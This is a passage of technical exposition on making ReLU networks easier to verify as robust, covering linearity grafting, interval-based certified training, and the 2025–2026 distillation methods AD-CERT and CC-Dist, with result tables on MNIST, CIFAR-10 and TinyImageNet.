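*Linearity Grafting* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) removes the nonlinearity of selected neurons instead of encouraging them to become stable. It replaces each neuron's ReLU with a linear function y = pz + q, where the slope p and constant q are learned separately for each neuron. A linear neuron has no active or inactive phase, so a verifier does not have to relax it or split on it, whatever the input or perturbation radius.

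Pruning a neuron is the special case of grafting where p = q = 0. Grafting is more flexible than pruning because the neuron can still pass information to the next layer. As with ReLU pruning, the proofs hold only for the changed network.

The small network shows how the two can differ. Suppose z2's ReLU becomes z2/2. Then

w_2.5 = a1 + (x1 − x2)/2 − x1 − 0.5

and the upper line a1 ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 gives w_2.5 ≤ 0.5. The verifier gets m ≥ 0.25 at the root and needs one node instead of seven. If z2's output is zero instead, the same line gives w_2.5 ≤ (x2 − x1)/2 + 0.5, which reaches 1.5 at (−1, 1), so the verifier still has to split z1. Both changed networks have the same unstable neurons, z1 and w_2.5. Both also differ from the original. At (1, −1), the original has w_2.5 = 0.5 and the grafted network has −0.5.

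Chen and colleagues start from an adversarially trained network. They rank neurons by the number of images on which each is possibly unstable, and by importance, which they estimate from the size of the gradient at the neuron's output. They graft the neurons that are often unstable but unimportant, then train the whole network for another 100 epochs.

The choice of which neurons to graft strongly affects both test accuracy and the share of images that the verifier can prove robust. On a large convolutional CIFAR-10 network, grafting the least important half of the neurons kept test accuracy at 82.35%, but the verifier proved only 2.1% of the images robust. Choosing neurons by instability alone raised the proven share to 38.7% but lowered test accuracy to 59.39%. Combining the two rankings gave a proven share of 39.1% and a test accuracy of 62.23%.

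The next table compares grafting with a pruning method that removes the smallest activations. All results use α,β-CROWN with a time limit of 300 seconds. The times exclude images that the network misclassified and images whose classification an attack changed.

| Network | Change | Unstable | Proved robust | Test accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, large, ε = 0.1 | none | 31.3% | 0.1% | 99.29% | 262 s |
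| | 50% pruned | 7.4% | 4.2% | 99.22% | 293 s |
| | 50% grafted | 5.9% | 82.3% | 98.68% | 40 s |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B, 2/255 | none | 15.9% | 37.4% | 79.95% | 128 s |
| | 50% pruned | 6.3% | 47.3% | 75.10% | 59 s |
| | 50% grafted | 5.4% | 50.4% | 74.08% | 39 s |
| | 80% grafted | 1.9% | 44.4% | 61.20% | 15 s |

The MNIST rows give another reason not to rely on the number of unstable neurons. Pruning and grafting left similar shares of unstable neurons, but the verifier proved about 20 times as many images robust after grafting as after pruning.

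Giving the selected neurons a trained slope can be only slightly better than setting their outputs to zero. Chen and colleagues tried the second option on CNN-B, selecting neurons in the same way. They proved 48.4% of inputs robust, about two points fewer than with grafting, and test accuracy was 73.19%, about one point lower. Most of the gain on that network therefore came from removing the nonlinearity of well-chosen neurons.

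Too much grafting is harmful. Grafting 80% of CNN-B's neurons sped up verification but made the network much less accurate, so the proved share fell by six percentage points.

Grafting also made it possible to verify larger networks. On a CIFAR-10 network with 17.2 million parameters, the verifier ran out of memory on a 48 GB graphics card because so many neurons were unstable. After Chen and colleagues grafted half of the neurons, the verifier proved 28.3% of the images robust, but test accuracy fell from 90.68% to 62.62%.

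### How certified training changes stability

Certified training lowers a proven upper bound on the worst loss in the ball, whereas adversarial training lowers only the loss at a point found by an attack. The simplest form of certified training uses interval arithmetic to compute a lower bound on each margin, then computes the loss from these bounds instead of the network's actual margins. This loss falls when the margins grow or the intervals narrow.

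What a ReLU does to the width of an interval depends on the neuron's class:

- Always inactive: the width becomes 0.
- Always active: the width stays u − l.
- Possibly unstable: the width becomes u.

In the small network on the square of radius 1, the interval of z4 shrinks from width 2 to 0, the interval of z1 shrinks from 4 to 2, and the interval of z3 keeps its width of 2. Making neurons always inactive is therefore an easy way to narrow the intervals.

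*Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (2021) reports this bias towards inactive neurons in networks trained with interval bounds. A network loses capacity if too many of its neurons are always inactive. The bias is stronger when the warm-up, during which the training radius gradually grows from zero, is short.

*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) reports that only about 1% of neurons remain unstable after certified training, for the networks and radii common in that literature. In the adversarially trained networks of Chen and colleagues, the share was between 11% and 31%, though the architectures differ. *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark of certified training methods, finds that certified networks have sparser activations. This is consistent with the bias towards inactive neurons, but a neuron that is inactive at an image may still be unstable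 in the ball around it.

De Bartolomeis and colleagues found that certified training on CIFAR-10 gave a test error up to 25 percentage points higher than adversarial training. They suspect that unstable neurons are one cause of this gap.

Training with tighter bounds does not reliably help. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, point out that training with linear relaxations has consistently produced worse networks than training with intervals. Earlier research attributes this to a loss function that has more jumps and is harder to optimize. De Bartolomeis and colleagues found the opposite for L_2 balls and for small L_∞ balls.

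A more successful approach applies the intervals less strictly. *Certified Training* (2022) introduced SABR, which computes intervals only for a small box around an adversarial example inside the ball. Smaller input intervals leave fewer neurons with bounds on both sides of zero, so training restricts the network less. The loss no longer bounds the worst case over the whole ball, but proofs remain sound because an exact verifier checks the finished network.

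### The best results of 2025 and 2026

The leading methods combine adversarial and certified training. A simple combination is

loss = (1 − λ) · adversarial loss + λ · interval loss

with λ between 0 and 1. Melis and colleagues replace the adversarial loss with a term that trains the network to give, on attacked images, the same class probabilities as an adversarially trained "teacher" gives on the original images. They call the method AD-CERT.

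A very small weight on the intervals can be enough. On TinyImageNet, Melis and colleagues tried eight values of λ between 0.0005 and 0.05. Lowering λ raised test accuracy. It also raised the share of images proved robust at first, but below a certain value of λ this share dropped sharply.

The table gives their results. α,β-CROWN verified the networks. The last column shows the test accuracy of the teacher, which has the same architecture.

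| Task | Proved robust | Test accuracy | Teacher's test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.53% | 99.25% | 99.47% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.98% | 98.85% | 99.43% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 65.08% | 79.21% | 88.67% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 35.84% | 53.69% | 73.55% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 28.19% | 40.06% | 46.78% |

These are the highest proved shares for ReLU networks in their comparison. SortNet, which uses a different kind of neuron, reaches 40.39% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, training with intervals alone gives a proved share of 55.99% and a test accuracy of 67.49%, so the combination improved both by about ten points.

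Test accuracy drops slightly on MNIST but by almost 20 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. For each teacher, α,β-CROWN failed to prove any of the first ten images robust within 1,000 seconds.

CC-Dist, introduced in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026), also trains with a teacher but matches the values in the last hidden layer instead of the class probabilities. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CC-Dist has a test accuracy of 81.55%, which is higher than AD-CERT's, and a proved share of 64.60%, which is slightly lower. At 8/255 the two methods' proved shares differ by 0.3 points, while De Palma gives an uncertainty of 0.5 points for the average of six CC-Dist runs. Such small differences do not establish which method is better. *CTBENCH* found that much of the claimed progress of recent methods disappeared once older methods were tuned equally carefully.

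In De Palma's comparison of the student and teacher on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation radius of 2/255, the teacher was slightly more accurate under a strong attack, but its robustness was much harder to prove. Under the attack, the teacher classified 73.26% of the test images correctly and the student 70.71%. A verifier with a limit of 600 seconds proved only 1.2% of the first 500 images robust for the teacher, compared with 64.4% for the student.

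De Palma also tested IBP-R, which resembles the stability penalty because it adds a penalty on the area of the relaxations to adversarial training. Without a teacher, IBP-R had a proved share of 60.84% on the same task, while CC-IBP, which mixes attacked margins with interval bounds, reached 63.51% at about the same test accuracy. Penalizing the relaxation directly was therefore somewhat less effective than putting the interval bounds into the classification loss.

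Neither Melis and colleagues nor De Palma reports counts of unstable neurons with the main results. Their networks are much easier to verify than the teachers, but the published accuracies aren't enough to tell how much of this comes from fewer unstable neurons and how much from tighter bounds or larger margins.
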